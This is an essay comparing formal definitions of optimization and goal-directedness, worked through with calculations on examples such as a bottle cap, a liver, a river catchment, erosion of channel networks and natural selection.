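Suppose a bottle contains ten water molecules, and each would be equally likely to be inside or outside if the bottle had no cap. Only one of the 1,024 possible arrangements has all ten inside, so the capped bottle scores 10 bits by Yudkowsky's measure, compared with 4 for the thermostat that kept a room comfortable. On the same assumption, a real half-liter bottle would score about 1.7 × 10²⁵ bits, one for each molecule.

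We can replace the even odds with a default distribution, as in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by asking what would happen in an open bottle. The answer depends on how long we wait. Suppose a molecule has a 50% chance of still being in the open bottle after a month, a 25% chance after two months, and so on. The score then rises by 10 bits each month.

| Baseline | Chance that a given molecule is still inside | Score for keeping all ten |
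|---|---|---|
| Open bottle after one minute | 99.998% | 0.0002 bits |
| Open bottle after one month | 50% | 10 bits |
| Open bottle after one year | 0.02% | 120 bits |

The cap does the same thing in every row. If we also compared it with a loose cap that lets water out at a tenth of the rate, it would score 1 bit after a month.

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski explains why the baseline is hard to choose. A search algorithm has an explicit list of options, so an analyst can compare its choice with a random one from the list. Something that acts in the world takes only one path, so the analyst has to decide what else could have happened.

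### When the basin and the target are the same

Flint's definition gives the opposite result for the cap. The basin of attraction and the target set both consist of every arrangement with the water inside the bottle, so the system doesn't converge on anything. Flint compares it to a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay together but don't tend to assemble from elsewhere. He adds that if someone moves a molecule out of the bottle, the cap won't bring it back. He notes that this is the same point, because if escaped molecules did return, the basin would be larger than the target.

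One reader objected that water in a bottle cap evaporates, so the cap ends up dry from many different starting points, which looks like convergence. Flint replied that his example was about a cap on a bottle. But he agreed that a container that evaporated water from anywhere inside it and condensed it in the center would be an optimizing system, with no more agency than a ball rolling downhill.

The objection has the odd consequence that an open bottle in a dry room is an optimizing system if we track only the amount of water. The bottle ends up empty however much water it starts with, and topping it up only delays this, so its target is emptiness. Putting the cap on stops it from being an optimizing system in this sense. But if we track where the water is inside a capped bottle, that bottle converges too, because the water settles at the bottom again after a shake. Flint's verdict on the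 cap holds if we track only which molecules are inside.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* translates Flint's examples into Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbors are on. The counterpart of the bottle cap is a "block", a two-by-two square of live cells that never changes. The essay doesn't count the block as an optimizing system, but it does count the "eater", a pattern that can survive some collisions. The difference is one of degree, since the block's basin is slightly larger than its target. A block that loses one cell grows it back on the next step, but adding a live cell right beside the block makes the entire pattern disappear within four steps.

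Another of Flint's readers imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position, and which gives up that goal once anyone disturbs the pieces. If we look only at the chess set, the AI's basin and target are the same, so Flint's definition would exclude the AI along with the cap. Including the rest of the room probably solves this, because the AI will act to stop a child who reaches for a pawn, whereas a cap does nothing to stop a hand that starts to unscrew it.

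Dovetail still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case, because adding a cap is a tiny change that greatly reduces the number of states the water can reach. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished note, suggests treating constraint as the more basic idea. Its test is whether the worst state the system could be in after a chosen time is good enough. In the worst case, a bottle with a sound cap has all ten molecules inside, and a bottle without one has none. This test describes what the cap does without assigning it a purpose or requiring probabilities, but it doesn't distinguish caps from agents.

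### One option or two

MacDermott and colleagues don't calculate MEG for a bottle cap, but we can use their formula to do it. For a single choice, the highest score is the logarithm of the number of options. If the cap has only one state, it scores ln 1, which is 0. If we instead treat "open" and "closed" as its options and keeping the water in as its goal, the cap always takes the better option and scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the same as a mouse that always goes to the cheese. With Filan's alternatives as the options (tight, loose, holed or missing), it scores ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

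MEG doesn't determine which list is right. Choosing a list on the grounds that a cap can't open itself requires someone to decide what a system "can" do before measuring whether it has a goal.

A more demanding goal partly solves the problem. Suppose the bottle's owner is thirsty half the time, and the goal is for the bottle to be open only when the owner is thirsty. A lid that opened itself at the right moments would score 0.69, while an ordinary cap would be right only half the time and score 0, even with two options. But if the owner is thirsty only 1% of the time, the ordinary cap is right 99% of the time and scores 0.64. The test separates the cap from the automatic lid only if the better option changes often enough.

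### The rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues warn that the agent-versus-device test may count their pipe-blocking rock as an agent. They don't work through the case, but we can check it with the formulas that Orseau and colleagues used in the grid world.

Suppose an observer looks at the pipe ten times and finds it blocked every time. If the only possible outputs are "blocked" and "open", and the only goal on the list is to stop the water, then both descriptions have a likelihood of 1/11, so the test can't distinguish between them.

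Now suppose there are four possible outputs (no flow, a trickle, half flow and full flow) and four equally weighted goals, one for each. The calculation becomes:

device likelihood = 3! × 10! ÷ 13! = 1/286

agent likelihood = 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44

The probability that the rock is an agent is about 87%, so Kenton and colleagues are right about this version of the test.

The agent description scores higher because each goal picks out one output from the start, whereas the device description allows any mixture of the four outputs and has to be fitted to the one the rock produces. If each device rule also picks one output and allows for errors at an unknown rate, the device likelihood rises to 1/44, which ties the two. The general version of the test favors shorter descriptions, and "always blocked" is probably at least as short as "let through as little water as possible". Watching the same rock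 in the same pipe for longer won't help decide between the descriptions, because both predict the same thing.

Trying the rock in other pipes does help. Suppose there are ten pipes of different widths and ten possible rock sizes, each of which fits one pipe, and treat the rock's size as its output. A rule that the rock always has this size has a likelihood of 1/10 × 1/11, or 1/110. To pursue the goal of blocking pipes, the rock would need a different size for each pipe, and it has the right size for only one. The odds in favor of a device are then 9⁹, or about 387 million to one, even if blocking pipes is the only goal on the list. The test can therefore classify the rock as a device if the observer tries it in enough pipes, but it doesn't require the observer to do so.

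### A simpler description, and the liver

Filan admitted that the bottle cap wasn't a very convincing counterexample to Yudkowsky. The condition in *Measuring Optimization Power* that stops us from saying a coin wants something also applies to the cap, because it is simpler to describe the cap as a rigid object of a certain shape.

Yudkowsky also suggests that talk of optimization is useful when people can disturb a system so much that they can't predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. A capped bottle fits that description well, because nobody can predict where each molecule will go when someone shakes it, only that they will all stay inside. The bottle is ruled out only because its rigid wall explains this just as well as talk of optimization would. Yudkowsky accepts that this test depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human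 brain as moving parts, without mentioning the person's goals. It would then have the same reason not to call people optimizers as we have not to call bottle caps optimizers.

Filan's second counterexample was his liver, which is too complex for a short mechanical description. Without it he would die and stop earning money. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to imagine anything the liver could do to make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

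Suppose that without a working liver, someone would have a one-in-a-million chance of ending the year with as much money. The liver then scores 20 bits for the bank balance. The person's heart and the air in the office would get similar scores. Comparing what happens with and without a part credits each indispensable part with the whole result, so we can't tell from the scores which part, if any, is pursuing that result.

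Flint answers that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system. As with the tree, he declines to single out a part that does the optimizing. A car won't move without its fuel pump, but that doesn't make the pump the source of its motion. Filan replied that he would happily call a liver an optimizer, since it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep the body stable, but that he was asking whether it was optimizing his income.

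One reader suggested that because the liver affects income only by affecting health, health is the more plausible goal. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about intermediate variables supports this, since it implies that the liver's MEG for health is at least as high as its MEG for money. But if the liver affects health only through blood chemistry, its MEG for blood chemistry must be at least as high as its MEG for health, and so on down to its immediate physical effects. The reader anticipated this problem and proposed a penalty for complicated goals. The penalty would vary between observers, because "removes toxins from the blood" is a simple description for a doctor but not for someone who knows no physiology.

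### Three other repairs

Another reader pointed out that both of Filan's examples came from powerful optimizers, since engineers designed the cap and evolution produced the liver. Perhaps comparing what happens with and without an object detects whether it is downstream from an optimizer. Filan objected that Holiday Inns couldn't exist without the Earth's crust, but that doesn't mean the crust came from something optimizing for Holiday Inns. The rock in the pipe raises a similar problem, because removing it would greatly change the flow of water even though nobody chose or shaped it to block the pipe. We need other evidence, such as a factory's records, to learn whether an optimizer produced an object.

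One reader instead suggested that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two possible responses, and link what it senses to how it responds in a way that tends to serve the goal. A bottle cap fails this test because it senses nothing and has only one response. The liver senses the blood, but the blood is a very poor guide to a bank balance, so the liver doesn't count as optimizing one. The reader was less sure about bubbles in boiling water, which would count as seeking low pressure if we assume they could have moved another way. Whether the cap scored 0 or 0.69 under MEG depended on the same choice about which alternatives to allow.

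Demski draws a similar line in *Selection vs Control*. Bottle caps have no meaningful sensors or actuators, so they may do a job very well, but only in a very predictable way. Demski thinks someone could invent a measure of "control power" that scores caps very low and thermostats high, even though neither does any searching. Some cases would still be unclear. The weighted valve on a pressure cooker arguably senses and responds, since it lifts when the pressure gets too high and drops when the pressure falls, but it is just a weight sitting on a hole. This ambiguity may be acceptable, because the valve behaves more like a thermostat than a cap does.

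The last repair compares an ordinary cap with a superintelligent one that is determined to stay on its bottle and has arms for making whatever it needs. Both stay on when nobody touches them, but only the superintelligent cap stays on when people try hard to remove it. On this view, a real optimizer succeeds in many more environments, including ones where somebody is working against it.

Another reader asked how to count or weight these environments, and noted that boulders outperform people at many tasks in realistic conditions. Suppose nobody touches the bottle in 990 out of 1,000 situations, and someone tries to open it in the other ten. The ordinary cap succeeds 99% of the time and the superintelligent one 100%. Giving the two kinds of situation equal weight lowers the ordinary cap's success rate to 50%. A lid welded to a steel bottle would do better than a plastic cap with either weighting,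 though it is no more able to respond. Success in many environments seems to be good evidence of an optimizer only when different environments require different actions.

### When removing the optimizer improves the result

The cap and the liver make a large difference to an outcome without optimizing for it. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan constructs the opposite kind of case, based on a thought experiment about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. Alice seems responsible even though Bob would have been shot whatever she decided.

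In Filan's version, he is playing Go and thinking carefully about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan disappears or starts playing very badly. Removing Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win. A definition that compares the outcome with what would happen without him implies that he isn't optimizing to win, and may even imply that he is optimizing to lose.

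Suppose Filan wins 70% of games against this opponent and Shin would win 99% in his place. With Filan's absence as the baseline, each win scores only 0.01 bits, and each loss scores 6.6 bits if we rank losing above winning. Averaged over all his games, Filan's play scores about 0.01 bits for winning and 2 bits for losing. If Shin were as good as Filan, removing Filan would not change his side's chances, although he would still be choosing every move in order to win.

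Filan thinks that Flint's definition gives the right answer, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker than he is. MEG may not, because if the model of the game includes Shin, Filan's side is most likely to win if he plays very badly, so his good moves would count against his having that goal.

A commenter wasn't sure the counterexample works. Failing to let Shin play would be a mistake if Filan's only goal were for his side to win, but if he wants to win by himself or have fun, he may be pursuing that goal very well. The commenter saw that this defense could excuse too much, and suggested allowing only simple goals.

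That still leaves the problem that Filan doesn't know Shin is there. The commenter gave another example, in which a woman who loves paintings has spent her life in a room with a button. People have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. Under a test based on the button's real effects, she would count as wanting to destroy paintings. To avoid this, the commenter thought, an analyst has to work out what she believes or evaluate her choices using some standard set of beliefs. The second option would make anyone with different beliefs look foolish.

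Using Filan's own beliefs would change the baseline in the Go game. He expects his side to forfeit if he disappears, so his wins would score highly. An analyst can't get a baseline for a bottle cap this way, because the cap has no beliefs about what would happen without it.

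## Rivers and landscapes that funnel what moves through them

Unlike a bottle cap, which keeps water in place, a river valley carries water from a wide area to a single place. We can model a catchment (the land that drains into one river) as a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 cells. Each cell has a height, and the grid has no hollows where water could collect. Rain that lands on any cell runs downhill and leaves through the only outlet, a gap at the lowest point of the edge.

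If the baseline is that a drop stays on the cell where it lands, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being at the outlet. The valley therefore scores 10 bits by Yudkowsky's measure, the same as a cap that keeps ten molecules in a bottle. If the baseline is a flat plateau, where a drop is equally likely to run off any of the 124 edge cells, the valley scores about 7 bits. If the baseline is water flowing through the valley as it is, the score is 0.

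The valley meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system, because its basin of attraction has 1,024 cells and its target set has one. Moving a bucket of water elsewhere in the catchment changes only how long the water takes to reach the outlet. Pouring it over the ridge sends it down a different river, so the ridge is the edge of the basin.

### A rule of one line

A very short rule predicts where the water goes: it moves to the lowest neighboring cell. Suppose an observer watches a drop make 20 moves, each to one of four neighbors, and that one of the four is always the best move for reaching the outlet quickly. Rivers wind, so suppose the drop makes the best move only 15 times. The rule predicts all 20 moves. With the formulas that Orseau and colleagues used in the grid world:

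device likelihood = 1/21

agent likelihood = (1/3)⁵ ÷ (21 × 15,504)

Here 15,504 is the number of ways to choose 15 moves out of 20. If the observer considers only this rule and this goal and weights them equally, the odds are about 3.8 million to one that the water is a device. In a perfectly straight canal, the goal would also predict every move, so the test couldn't distinguish it from the rule.

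The observer could keep describing the drop as an agent by changing its goal to getting as low as possible, which seems to explain the bends. But this goal and the rule make different predictions about a drop in a hollow. A drop that planned ahead to get as low as possible would climb out to reach lower ground beyond the hollow, while the rule predicts that the drop will stay, which is what water does.

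Likewise, the falling stone that Orseau and colleagues borrow from Dennett is better described as a device because a short rule predicts its path and a goal doesn't.

### Whether the water has a choice

Under MEG, the score depends on which moves the analyst thinks the water could have made. If water can only take the steepest way down, it has one option at each cell and scores 0. If all four neighbors count as options and the goal is to reach the outlet quickly, the water scores about 11 nats out of a possible 27.7, assuming the other three moves are equally bad.

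The analyst could also count only the lower neighbors as options, since water doesn't flow uphill. If the goal is to reach the outlet, however long it takes, the score is again 0, because every downhill route in this catchment ends there and a system scores 0 for a goal that its choices can't affect. This list of options seems the most reasonable, because it separates what the water does from results that the valley's shape makes inevitable.

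The river fails Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test, which requires a change in the rule that determines which way water flows. An earthquake that tilts the land changes the map of which way water flows from each cell, but the rule that produces the map, which is to flow downhill, stays the same. If the analyst treated the map as the river's policy instead, the river would appear to adapt.

Even an analyst who prefers to use the map can see that the river isn't adapting to reach the outlet. Suppose the ground slopes down from one cell in two directions, more steeply on the left, and both routes lead to the outlet. An engineer then digs a shaft a kilometer down the left route, and anything going that way now falls into a cave. A hiker heading for the outlet who knew about the shaft would go right. The water keeps going left because the slope at that cell hasn't changed.

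### Dams and detours

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. With nothing in the way, the filings move straight to the magnet and Romeo goes straight to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way. James concluded that the filings have a fixed path, and whether they arrive depends on accidents, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path as needed.

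A river does somewhat better than the filings. Suppose a landslide leaves a dam 10 meters high, and the valley behind it can hold 10 million cubic meters of water. A river carrying 5 cubic meters a second fills the valley in 23 days and then spills over the top, which looks like the result of a search for a way past.

But whether the water gets past the dam still depends on accidents of climate and terrain. In a hot, dry place, the lake may lose water to evaporation as fast as the river brings it, and never reach the top of the dam. If the ridge beside the lake has a gap only 8 meters above the riverbed, the water spills into the next valley and leaves by a different outlet. A river may bend away from its outlet on the map, but it never climbs a hill to find a better way down, whereas Romeo will walk away from Juliet to reach a gate.

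James's contrast separates people from rivers, but it groups thermostats with rivers. A simple thermostat runs the heater whenever the room is too cold, whether or not that warms the room. It never lets the room get colder for an hour so that it can be warmer later.

### Trenches and dials

People have been redirecting rivers for thousands of years, so rivers are retargetable to some extent. Flint requires the change to be microscopic. Turning a thermostat's dial by ten degrees is hardly more work than turning it by one, but the amount of digging needed to redirect a river depends on where someone wants it to go. Suppose each cell in the model catchment is 100 meters wide and a trench is 5 meters wide. Cutting a new outlet next to the old one might take a trench 1 meter deep through one cell, which means moving 500 cubic meters of earth. If the other end of the valley is 32 meters higher,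 draining it from there would take a trench 3.2 kilometers long and about 16 meters deep on average, which means moving 256,000 cubic meters, or about 500 times as much.

Retargetability distinguishes thermostats from wild rivers, but not from an irrigation channel with a gate. A farmer can turn a wheel to send all the water to either of two fields. The water still flows downhill as it did before the gate, so the gate doesn't seem to make the channel more like an agent. Retargetability shows how easily someone else can put a system to use, but it doesn't show whether the system measures anything or corrects errors.

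### Systems that return to equilibrium

Philosophers had a similar argument in the twentieth century, when many of them, including Ernest Nagel, looked for two signs of goal-directed behavior. Behavior is plastic if it can reach the goal from different starting points or by different paths. It is persistent if it adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal. A river's behavior is both plastic and persistent, and so is that of a marble in a bowl or a pendulum coming to rest. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* calls this the equilibrium problem and includes water flowing downhill among the systems that aren't goal-directed.

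Nagel agreed that a definition covering nearly every process would be useless. He also required a goal-directed system to have separate parts that make coordinated corrections. These parts must be independent, meaning that no law of nature ties their states together. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing its steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the arms. But the laws of motion alone relate how far the marble has moved to the force that returns it.

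The lake behind a dam shows how fine this distinction is. The flow over a wide spillway is proportional to the depth of the water above its crest raised to the power 1.5. If the inflow doubles, a rise in depth from 10 to 16 centimeters is enough to double the outflow. The lake therefore keeps a fairly steady level without a sensor or any moving parts. It fails Nagel's requirement because the depth of the water fixes the outflow. A thermostat passes because a heater in a cold room can be on or off unless a thermostat controls it.

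Bedau considered several versions of the requirement and found a problem with each. Requiring two independent variables lets in a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes that pendulum but lets in one with a steel weight and a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water, because each responds to the blood and not to the other.

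In a later version, Nagel required the system's own structure to produce the balance, so that taking the system apart would destroy the balance. Bedau answered that shattering the bowl also stops the marble from returning. Similarly, bulldozing a valley flat stops a river from returning to its course.

Bedau proposes that goal-directed behavior has to be good for something that has interests. Suppose an animal's organ of balance works like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves as it would in any bowl, but its motion helps the animal stay upright, so it is part of a goal-directed system. The whirlpool in a draining bathtub lasts only as long as water keeps flowing in, but the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests.

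On this view, a river that drives a mill is part of the miller's goal-directed system, while an identical river on a lifeless planet has no goal. But a river also benefits the trout that live in it, and it seems wrong to say that it flows downhill for their sake. Bedau says only that the benefit must have the right role, and accepts that the idea needs more work. The formal tests don't consider benefit, so they would give both rivers the same result if the water moved in the same way.

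### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, set aside the search for a definition and measured the two properties instead. They define persistence as:

persistence = (share of moves toward the goal − R) ÷ (1 − R)

R is the share of moves that would be toward the goal by chance. The score is 0 for random movement and 1 for a system that always moves toward its goal. To measure plasticity, they plot the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal and fit a straight line:

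plasticity = 1 ÷ slope of the line

A system that goes straight to its goal from any distance has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra meter of starting distance adds two meters to the path, plasticity is 0.5.

Lee and McShea first used recordings of *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. They checked every half second whether each bacterium had moved toward the higher concentration. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) were in that direction. With R at 50%, that gives a persistence of 0.045. Plasticity was 0.71 for one finish line and 0.50 for another, but these figures include only the bacteria that reached the line while the camera was recording.

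In the other experiment, which had 40 trials, a person touched a metal plate with one finger to find a heat source hidden under it. Persistence was highest close to the source, where the person could feel the heat. Each extra unit of starting distance added about 5.7 steps to the search, which gives a plasticity of 0.18.

We can apply the same formulas to the drop that made the best move 15 times out of 20. One of every four available moves is best, so R is 0.25. If the other five moves leave the drop's distance unchanged, and paths from other distances wind just as much, the slope is 20/15.

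| System | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a chemical gradient | about 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| Person searching for heat by touch | 0.09 to 0.48, up to 12 units away | 0.18 |
| Water in the model catchment | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The water scores higher than the bacteria and the person on both measures. Lee and McShea warn that scores from very different settings aren't comparable, and they designed the measures for systems that people already agree have goals, so they would not conclude that the water is more goal-directed. They also set no cut-off score. They mainly conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria were high on one and low on the other.

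The water's persistence also depends on what counts as chance. Lee and McShea adjust R for walls and forces that limit where something can move but have nothing to do with its pursuit of the goal. If the analyst treats the slope of the ground as such a limit, anything drifting passively through the catchment would make the same 15 good moves in 20, so R rises to 0.75 and the water's persistence falls to 0. MEG changed in much the same way when the analyst removed uphill moves from the options.

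### Guidance from outside

McShea thinks a goal-directed thing is always directed by a larger structure outside it, which he calls a field. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) contrast this with Aristotle's view that living things have an inner nature that guides their growth. A bacterium finds food because it is inside a chemical gradient that can direct it from wherever it starts. For a drop of rain, the field would be gravity together with the shape of the land.

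Field theory therefore accepts rivers as goal-directed, but only to a low degree. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, ranks a falling rock lowest, because it can hardly leave its course. A ball in a bowl ranks a little higher, since it can roll away from the bottom and come back, and a homing torpedo much higher. Babcock also counts hurricanes as goal-directed. He rejects an account by the philosophers Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, who distinguish hurricanes and the water cycle from living things, whose parts maintain one another. He thinks this distinction may explain what is special about life, but explains less about what it takes to have a goal.

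Babcock imagines that scientists discover a law that predicts almost perfectly how microbes find food. The microbes would then seem more like falling rocks, but he argues that they would be less mysterious but just as goal-directed, because their behavior would not have changed. Under the agent-versus-device test, however, they could go from agents to devices, because a short enough law would improve the device description.

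Field theory overstates the role of the gradient. A dead bacterium in the same gradient just drifts, so something inside the living one must make it respond to the chemical. Water has no such mechanism that could fail, so it runs down any slope as long as it is liquid. The difference between bacteria and rivers doesn't seem to be only one of degree.

### Goals that a system never reaches

If having a goal depends on how a system actually behaves, it is hard to say what the goal is when the system never reaches it. Tugby, in *Teleology*, gives the example of a homing missile that misses because of a decoy. An obvious solution is to consider what the system would have done in other circumstances. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, tests this idea on a cat crouching at a mousehole. On this account, the cat's goal is to catch a mouse if it would have caught one that came out.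 But if its owner had offered it salmon at that moment, it would have ignored the mouse. The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, which by the same reasoning suggests that cream was its goal all along.

A dammed river has the second problem. If someone removed the dam, the water would run to its old outlet, and if someone cut a trench to the east, it would run east. If we counted every such possibility, the river would have as many goals as there are lower places someone could connect to it. If we excluded the trench because it would change the river's goal, we would be assuming that we already know the goal.

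Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real power of certain complex systems, one that explains facts about what they would do and can't be reduced to those facts. On this view, a missile has the power even in storage. This leaves open whether rivers are goal-directed, because Tugby doesn't say how plastic and persistent a power has to be, and notes that with a low threshold, most or even all powers might count. In *Teleology*, Tugby says the water cycle may well be goal-directed, and asks why we shouldn't accept that a ball in a bowl is too, only less so than a missile.

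### How erosion arranges the channels

During a single storm, the land stays much the same while water runs over it. Over many thousands of years, the water also reshapes the land, and the resulting networks of channels waste surprisingly little energy. Rinaldo, Rigon and colleagues review the theory of these optimal channel networks in *Evolution and selection of river networks* (2014). The theory gives each possible network a total rate of energy loss, up to a constant:

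energy loss = sum over all stretches of channel of (length × √area drained)

The formula follows from how rivers usually behave. Water loses energy at a rate proportional to its flow times the height it drops. The flow is roughly proportional to the area drained. Larger rivers are flatter, with a slope roughly proportional to one over the square root of that area. Multiplying flow by slope gives an energy loss per unit of length that is roughly proportional to the square root of the area.

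Because of the square root, merging streams can lower the total. Suppose two streams each drain 100 cells and run side by side for 10 cells. Together they contribute 2 × 10 × √100, or 200. If they share one channel instead, it contributes 10 × √200, or about 141. But streams may have to take a longer route to meet, so the best networks are a compromise between short routes and shared ones. They look like trees, with many small branches joining a few large ones.

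Researchers can search for such networks on a computer. The simplest program starts with any network that drains the whole grid, makes one random cell drain to a different neighbor, and keeps the change if total energy loss falls.

Researchers compare these results with real rivers by measuring the share of places in a basin that drain more than a given area. In real basins, this share falls roughly as the area to the power −0.43, across many kinds of rock and climate. Places that drain at least 100 times as much land are therefore about 7 times rarer. Networks found by a simple search match this pattern well. The network with the least possible energy loss has an exponent of −0.5, which would make those places 10 times rarer. Real river networks thus resemble the good but imperfect solutions that a simple search reaches and cannot improve.

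The computer program meets the internal-search criterion because it goes through possible networks and scores them with a formula it contains. The landscape ends up with similar networks, but nothing in it compares networks or represents the formula, so it isn't an optimizer in that sense. It still seems to be an optimizing system by Flint's definition, at least while rain keeps falling and the land keeps rising. Many different starting surfaces develop low-loss networks, and if a landslide blocks a channel, erosion eventually cuts another.

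The river also responds to the engineer's shaft through erosion, but the response takes it further from the outlet. Water falling into the shaft wears away the edge, and the steep section slowly moves upstream. When it reaches the place where the water turns left, the left-hand route becomes steeper, so the water is even less likely to go right.

Erosion also doesn't appear to pursue low energy loss for its own sake. Many physical laws describe a system as minimizing or maximizing some quantity, and Tugby notes that people often see something close to purpose in them. The quantity that erosion minimizes depends on how slopes change as rivers grow. If rock wore away according to a different law, slopes would change at a different rate, and erosion would no longer minimize the same quantity. To pass the adaptation test with low energy loss as its goal, a landscape would have to start eroding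 in a new way whenever the old way stopped saving energy.

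## Natural selection

A hawk diving on a vole is plainly pursuing a goal, but the hawk is a product of natural selection. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Okasha (2022) distinguishes organisms, which can be goal-directed, from the process of evolution, which may not be. The system to test here is the process, which consists of a population, its variants and the surroundings that affect how many offspring each variant leaves.

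The simplest model covers organisms that have one copy of each gene and reproduce without sex. If a variant's fitness is the average number of offspring its carriers leave, its share of the population changes as follows:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

### Ten bits from selection and ten from luck

Suppose one individual in 1,024 carries a variant with a fitness of 1.05, and everyone else has a fitness of 1. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 5% each generation. After about 284 generations, it has grown by a factor of 1,023², or about a million, and 1,023 in 1,024 individuals carry the variant. If the baseline is that shares never change, a randomly chosen individual has a 1 in 1,024 chance of carrying the variant, so a carrier scores 10 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. After 284 generations, nearly every individual has that score.

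A variant that has no effect on fitness can also score 10 bits. In a population of 1,024, some family lines die out by chance in each generation, until everyone descends from a single individual. Each of the original 1,024 is equally likely to be that ancestor. If the analyst waits to see whose variant has taken over and then names that outcome as the goal, the outcome had a probability of 1 in 1,024, which gives the 10 bits. But one of the 1,024 was bound to take over, and the analyst could have given any of them the same score.

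The analyst can avoid this by ranking the outcomes by fitness before looking. The neutral variant then scores 0, because every other outcome would have been just as good, while the 5% variant still scores 10 bits.

The two outcomes also differ as evidence of selection. Most new variants die out early, even helpful ones. The equation leaves out these losses because it assumes a population so large that chance averages out. If offspring numbers vary at random around the average, a single carrier of the 5% variant founds a lasting line only about 9% of the time. That is still nearly 100 times the chance for a neutral variant, so the takeover of a variant that raises fitness is good evidence of selection, while the takeover of a neutral variant is not evidence of it.

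### Peaks, cycles and decline

As long as each variant's fitness stays constant, the population and its surroundings form an optimizing system by Flint's definition. The share of the variant with a 5% fitness advantage approaches 100% from any starting point above zero. If a flood cuts that share to half, it returns to 1,023 in 1,024 after 142 generations. If the flood kills every carrier, the variant stays lost until a mutation produces it again, so a share of zero lies outside the basin of attraction.

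In 1932, the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured this kind of evolution as a population climbing a landscape in which height stands for mean fitness. The population may stop on a low peak if a valley separates it from a higher one. The picture is accurate for models with one gene, random mating and fixed fitnesses that differ only through survival, as Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. If any of these assumptions fails, the population is no longer guaranteed to climb. In 1964, Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak. This can happen because sex puts genes into new combinations, so a gene that helped a parent may harm offspring that inherit it with different genes.

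Mean fitness can also fall when a variant's fitness depends on what the rest of the population does. Suppose everyone's fitness is 1, plus 0.5 times the share of cooperators, plus 0.1 for anyone who is selfish. A population of cooperators has a mean fitness of 1.5. Selfish individuals are always 0.1 fitter than cooperators, so they take over, and mean fitness falls to 1.1. The population still meets Flint's definition, because it converges on selfishness from any mixture of the two types. But if the analyst ranks outcomes by mean fitness, the population has reached the worst one and scores 0 bits.

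In some populations, the mix of traits never settles. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males tend to outcompete blue ones, blue males outcompete yellow ones, and yellow males outcompete orange ones, so the most common color changes in a repeating cycle. An analyst could treat the whole cycle as the target set, but no ranking of the three colors makes every step an improvement.

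### What Fisher's theorem proves

Two famous results can seem to show that selection maximizes fitness. One is the Price equation, from the geneticist George Price, which gives the change in the average of any inherited trait:

change in average trait = [covariance of fitness and trait + average of (fitness × change in the trait from parent to offspring)] ÷ mean fitness

The second term is zero if offspring inherit the trait exactly. Suppose half of the population in the model above is selfish. Cooperators then have a fitness of 1.25 and selfish individuals 1.35, so the mean is 1.30. The covariance between fitness and selfishness is 0.025, and dividing it by 1.30 gives a rise of 1.9 percentage points in the selfish share in the next generation. The equation is true of any trait in any population because it only splits a change into two parts. It would also hold for a variant that was driving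 its species extinct, so it can't show that selection maximizes anything.

The other result is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. For a population with separate generations, Birch gives it as:

partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation in fitness that one can predict by adding up the average effects of each individual's genes. A variance can't be negative, so the partial change can't be either. The change is partial because the calculation holds each gene's average effect fixed, even if the real effect changes by the next generation.

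In the half-selfish population, the variance in fitness is 0.0025, so the partial change is an increase of 0.0019. The loss of some cooperators lowers everyone's fitness by 0.0096, so mean fitness falls by 0.0077 even though the theorem holds exactly. *The purpose of adaptation* also uses selfishness to illustrate Fisher's view, in which selection raises fitness while a deteriorating social environment lowers it by more.

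Fisher knew that mean fitness can fall, and built an example in which it does. In *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, Grafen (2020) defends the theorem as the right way to isolate selection's contribution, and complains that its critics offer no alternative. Birch objects that the part Fisher leaves out isn't independent of selection. That seems right in this example, since fitness fell only because selection had made selfishness more common. One reply is that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the other genes in the population. Birch answers that selection always changes the mix of genes, so it can never act in a constant environment when fitness depends on that mix.

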